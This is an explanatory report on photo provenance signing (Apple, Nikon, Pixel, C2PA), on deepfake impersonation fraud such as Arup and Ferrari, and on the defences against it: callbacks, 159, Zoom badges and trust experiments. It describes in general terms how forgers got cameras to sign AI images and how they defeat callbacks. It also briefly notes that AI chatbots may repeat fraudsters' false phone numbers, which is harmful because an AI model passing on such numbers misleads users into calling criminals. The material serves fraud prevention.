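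Software has to process those readings before anyone can view them as a picture. Each point on a sensor usually records only one colour, for instance, and the software fills in the others. When the photographer wants a viewable picture, the phone uploads the signed readings to Apple's servers, which check that the sensor and the phone's security chip belong to the same device. A neural network then scores how closely the readings resemble those of a real sensor, according to *Apple Reference Image* (Rechsteiner, 2026), so this authentication system includes a form of detection. The servers develop the picture and sign it with two algorithms, RSA and ML-DSA, so a forger would have to break both. Apple says that it cannot see the pictures, and it publishes the servers' code for experts to inspect.

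Apple's system also establishes a period within which each photograph was taken. The phone fetches a signed time token every 15 minutes on average and includes the latest one in the signed data. After taking the picture, it fetches another. If the tokens are from 9.00 and 9.16, the phone took the photograph between those times, so nobody could pass off a photograph taken during last year's flood as one taken this morning. The period is longer if the phone has been offline.

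The result is a fixed second copy, stored with the normal, editable photograph like a film negative. A viewer can compare the two to see what the photographer changed, but only people with Apple devices running the 2026 operating systems can view the fixed copy.

### The Nikon Z6III

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera in a software update on 27 August 2025. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw in the multiple-exposure mode, which combines several shots in one picture. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* reports that Horshack then obtained a valid signature for an image from a camera that had no signing function. Nikon confirmed the flaw on 4 September and suspended the signing service.

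In the following weeks Horshack used AI to generate a picture of a pug flying an airliner, converted it into Nikon's raw file format and used the multiple-exposure mode to get his camera to sign it. The signed picture was an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photograph of a screen, and it passed the C2PA check.

Nikon then revoked every certificate it had issued. It told customers that the credentials on their existing pictures were no longer valid as proof of origin, so honest photographers lost their evidence too.

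Revocation did not stop the forgeries at once. A camera deleted its certificate only when its owner next connected it to Nikon's online service, so an owner who stayed disconnected could keep signing new pictures. C2PA's software could check whether a certificate had been revoked, but the available tools did not do so by default, so the forged pug picture still passed. When Horshack turned the check on, his forgeries failed. He asked the developers of one widely used tool to make the check automatic, and said that Nikon had done everything it could.

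Nikon said it would announce on its website when the service would resume, but it is unclear whether it has. Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, published an AI-generated image with a valid signature from Google's Pixel Camera app, which has the higher assurance level. The problem is therefore not limited to Nikon, which had only just launched its feature.

Phones are hard to secure completely. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in October 2026, participants earned $560,000 for breaking into Pixel 10 phones (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*). A maker can fix software flaws once it learns of them, but Buchanan notes that it mostly can't patch the hardware of phones already sold. A viewer can't tell from a valid signature whether somebody had broken into the phone that made it.

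### Photographing a screen

A forger can also get a false picture signed without breaking the camera's security. The landowner who opposes the river wall could generate a picture of a dry high street, display it on a good monitor and photograph the monitor with a phone that signs its photos. The sensor correctly measures the light from the monitor, and the chip signs the result. Everything in the record is true, because a camera did capture these pixels at that time, but a viewer would be wrong to assume that the light came from a street.

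Developers raised this objection to Apple's system as soon as Apple published the design, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Depth data can reveal that a photo was taken of a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* checks that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat screen. One way to measure depth is to compare views from slightly different positions. If a phone moves 10 centimetres sideways, a lamp post 1 metre away shifts by about 5.7 degrees in its view and a house 10 metres away by about 0.6 degrees. If both were shown on a monitor half a metre away, both would shift by about 11 degrees.

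Some genuine subjects, such as letters and posters, are flat too, so a flat result doesn't prove fraud. A forger could also photograph a large projection screen from far enough away that it resembles a distant view.

Motion data would help most with video. If a phone signed its motion sensor readings along with the footage, a viewer's software could check that the picture moved when the phone did. If a forger held a phone still and filmed a monitor playing a generated clip that pans along a street, the readings would not match the footage. The forger could get around this by generating a clip with no camera movement and putting the phone on a tripod. Depth and motion checks make this kind of forgery harder, but neither would expose a real scene that someone had staged.

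### What happens to the record on social media

A valid manifest is useful only if it reaches the viewer. Anyone can remove it by taking a screenshot, and some social media sites remove it when a user uploads a file.

Young and colleagues looked at how platforms display Content Credentials by sharing one image on five of them. Microsoft's Designer program had generated the image, and its credentials were dated 17 February 2026.

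| Platform | What viewers saw |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | The Content Credentials icon appeared automatically, and selecting it opened the details |
| Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube | An AI label appeared when the person posting chose to add one |

So on four of the five, the label depended on the honesty of the person posting, even though the file already contained a signed record. The test covered only one AI-generated image and no camera photographs, and it checked what the platforms displayed, not whether they kept the record in the file. YouTube does read some camera records, since it labelled one of Buchanan's forged videos as captured with a camera. Google apparently removed the label after he publicised the forgery.

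### Sixty combinations

A signed record can be combined with two other methods so that a picture can still be traced if it loses its manifest. An invisible watermark, a pattern hidden in the pixels, can carry a reference number for a stored copy of the manifest. A fingerprint here is a code that stays the same after small changes to a picture, so a service can search a database for a match.

Young and colleagues worked out what a checker might find if a company used all three methods and attackers or errors interfered with some of them. They listed 60 combinations of results, and 20 of them gave high confidence that the file was the one the company had signed and that its record was unaltered.

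| Signed record | Combinations | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attached, and its hash matches the file | 16 | 16 |
| Attached, but its hash does not match | 22 | 2 |
| Missing | 22 | 2 |
| Total | 60 | 20 |

In the four cases where the attached record was missing or didn't match, the watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file. If a platform has compressed or resized the picture, the watermark may still lead to the manifest, but the hashes will differ and confidence drops to low. The watermark therefore restores high confidence when someone has removed the record without changing the picture. Fingerprints never gave high confidence by themselves, because two different pictures can have the same fingerprint.

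The proportion of 20 in 60 counts kinds of result rather than files, so it is not a success rate. The researchers expect that for now most files will have no usable record. The analysis also assumes that a company generated and signed the file in a well-protected data centre. High confidence means only that the company's statement has reached the viewer intact.

### Devices that sign offline

Young and colleagues are much less confident about signatures made on a user's own device. In a data centre, the administrators have good reason to keep the signing service trustworthy. On a laptop, the owner is the administrator and can alter any program, including the one that writes the manifest. Hardware can stop the owner from copying the secret key, but it does much less to stop an altered program from using the key to put a genuine signature on a false manifest.

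The researchers conclude that a conventional offline camera cannot give high-confidence results and that makers need to build secure hardware into their devices. They consider phones easier to protect than personal computers because a phone's system can restrict what its owner does and report whether the right app is running. Cheap cameras may have no secure chip.

This matters to honest users because viewers see the same icon for strong and weak signatures. If enough weak ones turn out to be false, people may stop trusting the strong ones. Since version 2.3 of the C2PA standard, certificates can state how secure the signing environment was, but in early 2026 C2PA had no guidance on how websites should show this to the public. Young and colleagues suggest showing people only high-confidence results. They do not suggest abandoning offline signing, because someone recording a disaster or an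 atrocity may have no connection.

### Reversal attacks

Forgers can also work in the other direction and make genuine pictures look synthetic. Young and colleagues call both directions reversal attacks.

Suppose the landowner downloads the genuine photograph of the flooded street and uses an AI tool to erase a traffic cone. The tool correctly signs a record that AI modified the picture and adds a watermark indicating the same. He posts the new version and invites everyone to check it. Even though every component has worked properly, a website that displays only "AI-modified" would lead residents to conclude that the flood was fake, when the water is exactly as the camera recorded it. The researchers propose showing viewers a small copy of the original and marking the area that changed, so they can see that only a traffic cone was removed.

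The landowner could use a detector for a similar trick. He could give the photograph to an image generator and ask for an image like it. A detector would correctly identify the new image as AI-generated, and he could present that verdict as evidence against the original. Young and colleagues argue that the only reliable protection is a signature on the original file.

An attacker can make an AI picture look genuine by stripping its record and signing it again with a certificate stolen from someone's device, adding the claim that a camera took it. The forgery passes until somebody reports the theft and the websites that check pictures update their lists. The Nikon case shows that this update can fail even when the problem is widely known.

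### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires generative AI providers to mark their output in a form that software can read, as far as technically feasible. According to Young and colleagues, this duty took effect in August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The duty applies to AI output, so a camera maker that does not sign its photos does not breach it.

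California goes further. Its AI Transparency Act applies to cameras and platforms as well as AI companies, in stages:

- *August 2026*: providers of generative AI must put a hidden mark in their output, offer users a visible one, and publish a tool that recognises them.
- *January 2027*: large online platforms must look for origin records in the files people post, show them to users and, where technically feasible, keep them.
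- *January 2028*: new cameras, phones and recorders made for sale in the state must give users the option of including an origin record.

These dates come from Young and colleagues' account in early 2026, when legislators were still amending the Act. The 2027 rule would change how platforms handle an image like Microsoft's test image, because they could no longer rely on the person posting to declare it.

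The researchers see two problems with the wording. The first is that it calls for marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", which nobody knows how to make. Beginners can remove visible marks, and skilled attackers can remove hidden ones. The second is that the rules for cameras and platforms accept any record that follows a widely adopted standard. That could include EXIF, the unsigned date and camera details in most digital photographs, which anyone can edit. A platform might then comply with the law by displaying a false date.

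### Newsrooms and courts

Signing works best where few people handle a file and each has reason to preserve the record, as at news agencies. Canon (2026) introduced a service in May 2026 for news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa that issues certificates, adds trusted timestamps and lets editors check a picture's history from its arrival in the newsroom to publication. Reuters tested the two Canon cameras beforehand and found that they reliably produced authenticated records. That finding applies to normal use, and Canon did not report any attempt to make the cameras sign a forgery. The capture time comes from the camera's own clock, which may be wrong.

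Newsrooms cannot refuse every altered file. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* points out that editors routinely crop pictures, correct the exposure and add captions, and that each of these changes the hash. But an agency can keep the signed original and compare it with the published version if anyone objects. It also knows its photographers and can ask them what they saw, which would expose most photographs of screens. A stranger who finds the same picture on social media cannot check the original or question the photographer.

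Courts and human rights investigators have a similar advantage, because they already log everyone who handles the evidence. Investigators have begun testing these methods on evidence of war crimes, and historians have used them to secure testimony from 60,000 genocide survivors, according to Poynter, which describes the projects as early prototypes. In court, the signature would rebut the accusation that somebody altered a photograph after it was taken. A defence lawyer could still ask whether the scene had been staged, and the court would need a witness or other footage to settle that.

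## Does calling back on a known channel stop impersonation?

A news agency that doubts a photograph can phone the photographer because it already has her number. In a trusted-channel callback, someone who receives a request likewise contacts the supposed sender through a number or address they already had. If the attacker doesn't control that number or address, the callback will expose the fraud, however good the imitation was. But it is hard to get people to call back while a familiar voice is telling them to hurry.

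### Why a better fake does not help

A father gets a call from what sounds like his daughter asking for money. If he judges by the voice, better voice cloning makes him easier to fool. If he hangs up and calls her, the network connects him to her phone, and the cloned voice plays no part in the second call.

He also learns whether she asked for the money, which a credential alone would not tell him.

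A fraud can still succeed if the victim doesn't call back, or if the call reaches the attacker. Assuming that everyone who skips the call pays, the share of attempts that succeed is:

*s = (1 − r) + r × h*

Here *r* is the share of false requests that people check by calling back, and *h* is the chance that the attacker controls the known channel. Suppose attackers control one known number in a hundred. If a company's staff call back on 60 per cent of false requests, about 41 per cent of attempts succeed. If they call back on 95 per cent, about 6 per cent succeed.

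The formula has no term for the quality of the fake, but a convincing fake can lower *r* because people who call back only when something seems odd will not call. A company can avoid this by requiring a callback for every payment of a certain kind.

### The Arup fraud

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent fraudsters HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million). The Hong Kong government describes the method in *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, a written answer to legislators that does not name the firm. An email that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain invited the employee to a video meeting about confidential transactions. Police believe the fraudsters prerecorded the meeting using public video and audio of the officer, so nobody on the screen could respond to the employee. Kong reports in *‘Everyone looked real’*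 that every participant except the victim was a fake version of a real person.

Fortune (2024) reported that the employee had doubts at first but put them aside. He then made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week, according to the South China Morning Post. He discovered the fraud when he checked with the head office in Britain. By the time police received a report on 29 January, the money was gone, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

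| Stage | What the fraudsters did | What a callback could have done |
|---|---|---|
| First message | Announced a secret transaction in the finance chief's name | Exposed the message before any meeting |
| Video meeting | Played fake recordings of the finance chief and colleagues | Shown that the real people had not attended |
| Payment orders | Ended the meeting on a pretext and sent instructions by instant message | Shown that the finance chief had not sent them |
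| Fifteen transfers | Collected the money in five accounts | Stopped all the later transfers if made after the first |

The check that finally exposed the fraud was in effect a callback, made about a week late. An earlier one would probably have worked, because the real finance chief's phone number was presumably still safe to use. Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, said in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025) that the attack had compromised none of the company's systems.

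In May 2024, fraudsters used the same approach on a trading company in Hong Kong. An employee received a WhatsApp message from a supposed finance chief, spent nearly 30 minutes in a video meeting, and sent almost HK$4 million.

### A question that ended a call

Ferrari avoided a similar loss in 2024. Someone who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, called another executive and asked for help with a confidential and urgent transaction. According to Fortune (2024), the executive asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

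The executive stayed on the incoming call and tested the caller with a shared secret, which is a related check but not a callback. He had begun to notice slightly mechanical intonation, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO* also describes. The case shows that a good question can stop an impostor, but not that people will ask one when the voice sounds perfect.

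An experiment with text chat suggests why shared secrets work and how they could fail. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a language model system to imitate one of the researchers, using ten years of his private messages. His friends and colleagues chatted with the system and a person, and had to pick the real man. When the person was a friend imitating him, they picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When the person was the real man, they picked the system in 7 of 20 rounds. The samples are too small to distinguish either result from guessing.

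The experiment's rules barred questions such as what someone had given a friend for a birthday, because such questions would have made the game trivial. But an attacker who had stolen the same ten years of messages might find the answer in them. A secret that the two people agreed on face to face and never wrote down is safer.

### Other ways to use a known channel

A finance department can build the callback into its payment process. When a request arrives to pay a new account, an employee calls the person who supposedly sent it, using a phone number from the company's own records, and reads out the amount and account number. A second employee releases the money only after that call. The account number matters because the person who answers may have been deceived too. A finance director can honestly confirm that she approved a supplier's invoice without knowing that someone has changed the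 bank details on it, so the department also has to call the supplier to check them.

Families can agree on a password for emergencies. This helps when a caller says she has lost her phone, because calling her usual number would be useless. But anyone who overhears the password can use it, and a fraudster can try to get it from another relative by posing as a daughter who has forgotten it.

Hong Kong police recommend several such checks. The city's Investor and Financial Education Council (IFEC, 2025) lists a code word agreed beforehand and confirmation of transfers through more than one channel. The police also suggest asking a video caller to turn their head and watching for distortions, which is a form of detection.

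Some banks let customers check a call without hanging up. Monzo, a British bank, shows customers in its app whether its staff are on the phone to them. The customer installed the app before the call, so the check doesn't depend on what the caller says. A fraudster can avoid the check by claiming to be from the police instead.

Britain also has a shared number for banks, 159, which phone companies route to the caller's own bank. MoneyWeek's *159* quotes the motto "Stop, hang up, call 159". This helps because fraudsters can fake the number shown on an incoming call but cannot easily redirect an outgoing one. Stop Scams UK, the industry group that runs the service, lists 27 participating banks and other financial firms in *Six new brands join 159*, which together cover 99.2 per cent of the country's current accounts. The group acknowledged in *159 passes one million calls* that a few phone companies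 had not connected to the service.

Signed caller ID makes false numbers harder to display. Under STIR/SHAKEN, the system that American phone companies use, the caller's company signs a short record of the two numbers, the time, and how far the company has verified the caller's right to use the number. The recipient's company checks the signature before the phone rings. A valid signature doesn't verify who is speaking, so a fraudster who rents a number legitimately can get one. Older telephone equipment also loses the record.

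Messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp offer a stronger link between two people. Each user's app holds its own keys, and both users can view a code computed from them. If the father and daughter compare codes in person and they match, he knows that later messages in that chat come from an app that holds her keys. The app can warn him if her keys change, which happens when she gets a new phone or when an attacker registers her number on another device. If someone steals her unlocked phone, the keys stay the same and he gets no warning.

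### Has 159 reduced fraud?

Stop Scams UK reported more than a million calls since the number's launch in September 2021 and, in a later announcement, over 1,300 a day. These figures don't show how many frauds the calls prevented, and some callers may have wanted to report money they had already lost.

Loss and case figures do not show whether 159 reduces impersonation fraud. Losses to criminals posing as banks or police fell by 28 per cent to £78.9 million in 2023, and cases fell by 37 per cent, according to Which?'s *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023*. But 159 was only one of several measures against fraud in those years. Lloyds (2026) recorded 4 per cent more bank and police impersonation cases in the year to June 2026 than in the year before, and 18 per cent more in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The 159 service may still have prevented a larger rise.

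Most payment fraud also falls outside its scope. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the criminal persuades the victim to send the money. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that such losses rose by 22 per cent to £316 million in the first half of 2026. Insurance Business' *Phone scams cause 28% of APP fraud losses* recommends that companies give staff a written instruction to use 159 after an unexpected payment request by phone, but as its title indicates, most of the losses do not start with phone scams. Someone who pays a fake investment firm, for example, has no reason to doubt her bank's identity.

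### World's badges for Zoom

World's badge for video meetings checks people inside the incoming contact instead of replacing it with a new one. It became generally available to Zoom's business customers on 18 October 2026. As Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, explains, the software compares three images of a participant's face:

- the signed picture that World's Orb took at enrolment, which the participant's phone stores
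- a live selfie taken in World's app
- frames from the Zoom video that the other participants see

If all three match, everyone in the meeting sees a badge on the participant's video tile. Zoom (2026) says that the comparison happens on the participant's device and that neither Zoom nor the other participants receive the personal data. Hosts can require the check before people enter and request another during the call.

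The badge would have made the Arup meeting harder to stage, because a recording of the finance chief's face would not have matched an Orb picture on a fraudster's phone. But the employee would have had to notice that the badges were missing and stop because of it. That works only if everyone expected at such a meeting has enrolled.

The badge also does not verify the participant's name. World confirms that a person is human and matches their own enrolment, so a fraudster could enrol as himself, join with his own face under the finance chief's name, and receive a badge. A close colleague would notice the wrong face, but a new employee or an outside supplier might not.

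The badge also stays active on a Zoom account after the check, for 24 hours by default and up to 30 days if the employer extends it. Someone who took over the account during that period might appear with the badge unless the host asked for a new check. Even when the right person has the badge, it covers only the meeting. Arup's employee received his payment orders afterwards by instant message, so he would still have needed to call to confirm them.

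There is little evidence yet of how companies use the badge. Torpey notes that World named no bank as a customer when it presented the product to the financial industry. Bain Capital's cryptocurrency arm and Pantera Capital, two of the early partners, had also bought World's cryptocurrency, so their interest is weak evidence of demand among other firms. Zoom presents the badge as an addition to its own deepfake detection.

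### How callbacks fail

A callback is only as safe as the channel it uses. In a SIM swap, a fraudster persuades a phone company to move someone's number to a SIM card he holds. If he has taken over the daughter's number, her father's callback reaches the fraudster. But he has to target her number in advance, and her phone loses service, so the method is harder to use on thousands of people at once.

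Attackers can also intercept the call at the caller's end. Malware on a phone can redirect a call meant for the bank while the screen shows the correct number. On British landlines, fraudsters used to stay on the line after the victim put the receiver down, play a dial tone and pretend to answer the next call. Calling from a different phone defeats both tricks.

Many people do not know the right number and look it up. Fraudsters publish false customer-service numbers online, and a search engine or AI chatbot may repeat them. The victim then calls the fraudster and is likely to trust him more because she made the call. The number on a bank card or an old bill is safer.

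Compromised accounts create the same problem for written replies. If a fraudster has broken into the finance director's email, he can answer a message sent to her usual address and confirm his own request. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that account takeover is a growing problem in Britain and helped push cases in the National Fraud Database above 220,000 in the first half of 2026, a record for that period. A request by email therefore needs a check by phone or in person.

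The other failures are social. Both the Arup and the Ferrari fraudsters asked for confidentiality, which gives the victim a reason not to consult colleagues who could expose the lie. Urgency leaves less time for a call, and a junior employee may fear annoying a senior manager by doubting her. A rule that applies to every request removes some of this pressure, because checking no longer singles anyone out. Managers have to follow the rule themselves, because if one executive demands an exception, staff learn to grant the next one.

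Callbacks do not help with first contacts. A company with a new supplier, or a woman who has just met someone on a dating site, has no earlier number to call. They need an introduction from someone they already trust, or a credential from an issuer they accept. Callbacks also fail if the daughter is abroad with her phone switched off, because her father can't reach her on the known channel. He can try a friend who is travelling with her, or wait, though the fraudster will urge him not to wait.

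### Why it suits a payment and not a public feed

Callbacks need little preparation but take up people's time at every check. When 159 launched, Which? said that calls cost the national rate, which most phone contracts include. A company's main cost is labour. A five-minute callback between two employees who each earn $60 an hour costs $10, so checking each of Arup's 15 transfers this way would have cost $150.

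A callback is worth making if the chance of fraud multiplied by the possible loss exceeds the cost of the call. Arup's transfers averaged about $1.7 million, so a $10 call that reliably exposed impostors would pay for itself if one request in 170,000 were fraudulent. At Lloyds, the average victim of an impersonation scam lost £3,516. A customer who values ten minutes of her time at £3 should call if she thinks there is more than about one chance in 1,200 that the request is fraudulent. By this measure, a £2 parking charge doesn't justify a call.

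| Method | Preparation | Work at each check |
|---|---|---|
| Callback | Knowing the right number | Several minutes for two people |
| Family password | One private conversation | Seconds |
| Proof of personhood | Enrolment, at an Orb for World's strongest check | Seconds to minutes on the user's phone |
| Verified credential | A wallet and an issuer's record | One approval on the phone |
| Capture-time signing | A camera that signs | None for the viewer, whose software checks the file |
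| Detection | None for the user | None until someone disputes the result |

The other methods move most of the work to enrolment or software. Tinder's product chief said that verifying a user used to take about half an hour and now takes two minutes with World, according to Biometric Update. Businesses that rely on World would also pay its planned fee.

On a public feed, callbacks take more time as the audience grows. If a million people saw the video of the flooded street and each spent five minutes calling the person who filmed it, they would use more than 83,000 hours, and she would have to answer a million calls. Most of them also don't know her or have her number. Signing the video takes her the same effort whether ten people or ten million check the signature.

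A payment request involves one recipient, one supposed sender and usually an existing relationship between them. A newspaper can recreate that situation for its readers by calling the person who filmed the flood, but the readers then have to trust the newspaper.

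## What follows when a post, photo or account carries no proof?

Most people who see the flood video on a public feed can't call the person who filmed it, and the video probably has no signature either. As signing spreads, viewers may start to treat any video without proof as a fake. How often they would be right depends mainly on how many genuine videos carry proof.

### The arithmetic of a missing signature

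Suppose that a share *f* of the items on a platform is fake, that a share *s* of the genuine items has a valid signature, and that no fake has one. The unsigned items then consist of all the fakes and whatever genuine items people did not sign. The chance that an unsigned item is fake is:

*f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − s))*

If 100 of 1,000 photographs are fake, *f* is 10 per cent. If 1 per cent of the 900 genuine photographs have a signature, 891 genuine photographs and all 100 fakes have none. About 10 per cent of the unsigned photographs are fake, so a viewer learns almost nothing from a missing signature. If half the genuine photographs have a signature, 450 do not, and the chance that an unsigned photograph is fake rises to 18 per cent. If 95 per cent have one, only 45 do not, and the chance rises to 69 per cent.

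An unsigned photograph is more likely to be fake than genuine only when fakes outnumber unsigned genuine photographs. If 10 per cent of photographs are fake, that happens once about 89 per cent of genuine ones are signed. If 1 per cent are fake, about 99 per cent of genuine ones must be signed.

Forgers can get valid signatures too, for example by photographing a screen. If a share *g* of the fakes has one, the formula becomes:

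*f(1 − g) / (f(1 − g) + (1 − f)(1 − s))*

The table keeps *f* at 10 per cent and compares no signed fakes with one signed fake in five.

| Genuine photographs with a signature | Chance that an unsigned one is fake, no signed fakes | Chance that an unsigned one is fake, 20% of fakes signed | Chance that a signed one is fake, 20% of fakes signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 8% | 69% |
| 50% | 18% | 15% | 4% |
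| 95% | 69% | 64% | 2% |

Signed fakes do the most damage when few honest people sign. In the first row, 20 fakes and 9 genuine photographs are signed, so a signed photograph is far more likely to be fake than an unsigned one. A signature is evidence that a photograph is genuine only if *s* is larger than *g*. In the early years *g* could well be larger, because forgers have a strong reason to get signatures and people taking everyday photographs have no reason to.

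### How much carries proof now

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets standards for the data inside news photographs, checks publishers' images every month. Its *Metawatch* (2026) found a C2PA record on about 40 of 7,350 images (0.54 per cent) from 477 publishers on 1 November 2026. If 10 per cent of images were fake and no fakes carried a record, a missing record would raise the chance that an image is fake from 10 to 10.05 per cent.

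Few of those records are likely to come from cameras. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) lists who signed the 15 records found in an earlier check of 6,845 images. OpenAI signed six, IPTC itself four, Adobe three and Canva two, and no camera maker signed any. The sample includes only the main image of up to 20 recent articles per site. IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) also explains that it is hard to tell whether a publisher never included the data or a delivery network removed it before it reached the reader.

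Accounts are in a similar position. Suppose a platform has a billion accounts and 4 per cent of them are false, as Meta estimated for its own services. Even if all of World's roughly 18 million members had verified accounts there, an unverified account would have only a 4.1 per cent chance of being false. If buyers of World IDs used 2 million of those 18 million for false accounts, 11 per cent of verified accounts would be false, nearly three times the platform's overall rate.

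### Why early signers gain little

A photographer who signs her picture protects it from the doubt viewers have about unsigned ones. In the example without signed fakes, an unsigned picture has a 10 per cent chance of being fake when almost nobody signs and a 69 per cent chance when 95 per cent do. The first signers therefore gain the least, and only if viewers notice and understand the signature.

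Suppose that signing takes a photographer some money and effort, and that she will sign only if it removes at least 20 points of doubt. She won't sign until about 56 per cent of genuine photographs are signed. Beyond that point, each new signer gives the others more reason to sign. Voluntary signing can therefore stall at a low level, even though it would sustain itself once it was widespread. A news agency willing to sign for a reduction of ten points has reason to start at once, which fits Canon's decision to sell its service to newsrooms.

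Readers and platforms also have few records to check. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) described a new browser extension that displayed C2PA records, but complained that almost no photographs online had them. The article blamed the industry for concentrating on labels for AI images instead of adding records to new photographs. Automatic signing, as on the Pixel 10, avoids this problem because the owner doesn't have to choose to add a record. California's 2028 rule for new cameras is weaker because it requires only that they offer the option.

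### How people respond to records and labels

The largest of the experiments on C2PA records found that they raise trust in news outlets. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026), in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, showed six news previews to each of 6,114 adults in the United States, Britain and Norway. The photographs had no record, the Content Credentials logo alone, the logo with the source, date and place, or the logo with a full panel that described checks and edits. Participants rated their trust in the outlet on a seven-point scale. Compared with no record, the logo raised trust by 0.13 points, the source details by 0.29 and the full panel by 0.50. In the United States the logo alone made no difference. Outlets that people trusted less, such as *The Sun*, gained slightly more than outlets such as the BBC.

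This experiment measured trust, not accuracy. It included no generated images, and the researchers made up details where the real ones were not public. Participants therefore gave outlets credit for information they could not check, and a forger with a convincing panel might get the same benefit.

In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Feng and colleagues had 595 people in the United States and Britain rate posts with honest and deceptive media in a mock social media feed, then rate the same feed again with C2PA records added. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the records often made people doubt deceptive media, particularly when a record showed that someone had combined several pictures. But when the record seemed unreliable, some people stopped believing honest media.

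It is unclear how many people would open a record at home. Trattner and colleagues printed the details under the picture, so nobody had to click. In *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026), 15 viewers each examined nine posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran. They consulted the creators' notes on AI use, but viewers who thought well of the notes did not reliably trust the content. People asked to assess posts for a study probably look more closely than people who are scrolling. If most readers see only a logo, the smallest effect in the larger experiment is the most realistic one.

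Labels also affect the items that don't have them. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Half the claims were true and half the images were AI-generated, in every combination. Only some participants saw "AI-Generated" labels. The labels made people less likely to believe claims with AI images, whether true or false, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. Participants seem to have treated the label as a judgment of whether the claim was true. Their ability to tell true claims from false ones, on a scale where 0 means guessing, was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a very small difference.

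Those labels marked AI images, whereas a signature marks genuine ones, so the effect on unmarked items should be the opposite. If platforms put a badge on signed photographs, people will probably trust unsigned ones less. Context also mattered in an experiment described in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), in which people read Airbnb profiles written by humans. Calling a profile AI-written reduced trust only when readers believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles.

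A missing AI label is also weak evidence that a person made something. LeeYouk cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which only 61 per cent of test uploads with standard signals of AI origin received a label.

Labeling an argument as human-written may not change how people respond to it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated message about a public policy. Some were told that an AI model had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest were told nothing. The message was about equally persuasive in all three groups. This result may not extend to photographs, because a reader can judge an argument without knowing who wrote it, while a news photograph is evidence only if a camera recorded the scene.

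Researchers know less about whether people want credentials for themselves. *Personhood Credentials: Human-Centered Design Recommendation Balancing Security, Usability, and Trust* (2025) is based on interviews with 23 people in the United States, the EU and Britain. Of the interviewees, 87 per cent had a bachelor's degree, 65 per cent had a background in technology, and all had used services that asked them to verify they were human. Such interviews can reveal worries and preferences, but not what share of the public would enrol. Sign-up figures are not much better evidence of demand, because World paid members in tokens and Danes may have downloaded AltID to prove their age.

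### The liar's dividend

In 2019 the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for what a guilty person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. According to an essay for the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, they reasoned that as people learn how realistic deepfakes have become, false claims that real footage is AI-generated become more persuasive. Particle News reports that President Trump, asked about footage of an object thrown from a White House window, said it was "probably AI", although his press team had indicated the video was real. He added that if something "really bad" happened, he might "just blame AI".

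In experiments described in a Brookings article, Schiff and colleagues surveyed more than 15,000 American adults between 2020 and 2022 about real political scandals. When people read about a scandal in text, a politician who called the story misinformation kept more support than one who apologised or said nothing. The results were inconclusive for video.

*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) found that politicians can benefit from falsely calling a real video a deepfake. The study showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring through a speech, with the claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false statement that the video was a deepfake. They rated the leadership of the politicians who lied at 4.1 and 4.4 out of 7, compared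 with about 3.0 for those who apologised. Participants who read the false statement were also more likely to think the video had been manipulated.

That belief explained only about a sixth of the liars' advantage. Some of the rest may come from the harm an apology does by confirming that the politician was drunk. The experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent, so its results can't separate the benefit of lying from the harm of confessing.

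A camera's signature would give the politician's critics an answer, but only for people willing to accept it. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analysed 106 of the most-liked comments on a post containing an AI-generated recording of Sudan's General al-Burhan. Most people who rejected the recording did so because the story conflicted with their politics, and some who believed the recording still rejected the story. Popular comments on one post do not represent Sudanese opinion, but they suggest that technical proof would have changed few of these commenters' minds. The online outlet Metodo Viral reports that government supporters in Iran dismissed an authentic video of a protester facing armed police, even after *The New York Times* had confirmed it and footage from other angles had appeared.

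For viewers who weigh the evidence, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) argue in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that wider signing is the most durable remedy. In their account, synthetic political media do harm by making genuine recordings less credible. Detectors lose accuracy over time, while the stock of signed recordings grows as long as the channels preserve the signatures.

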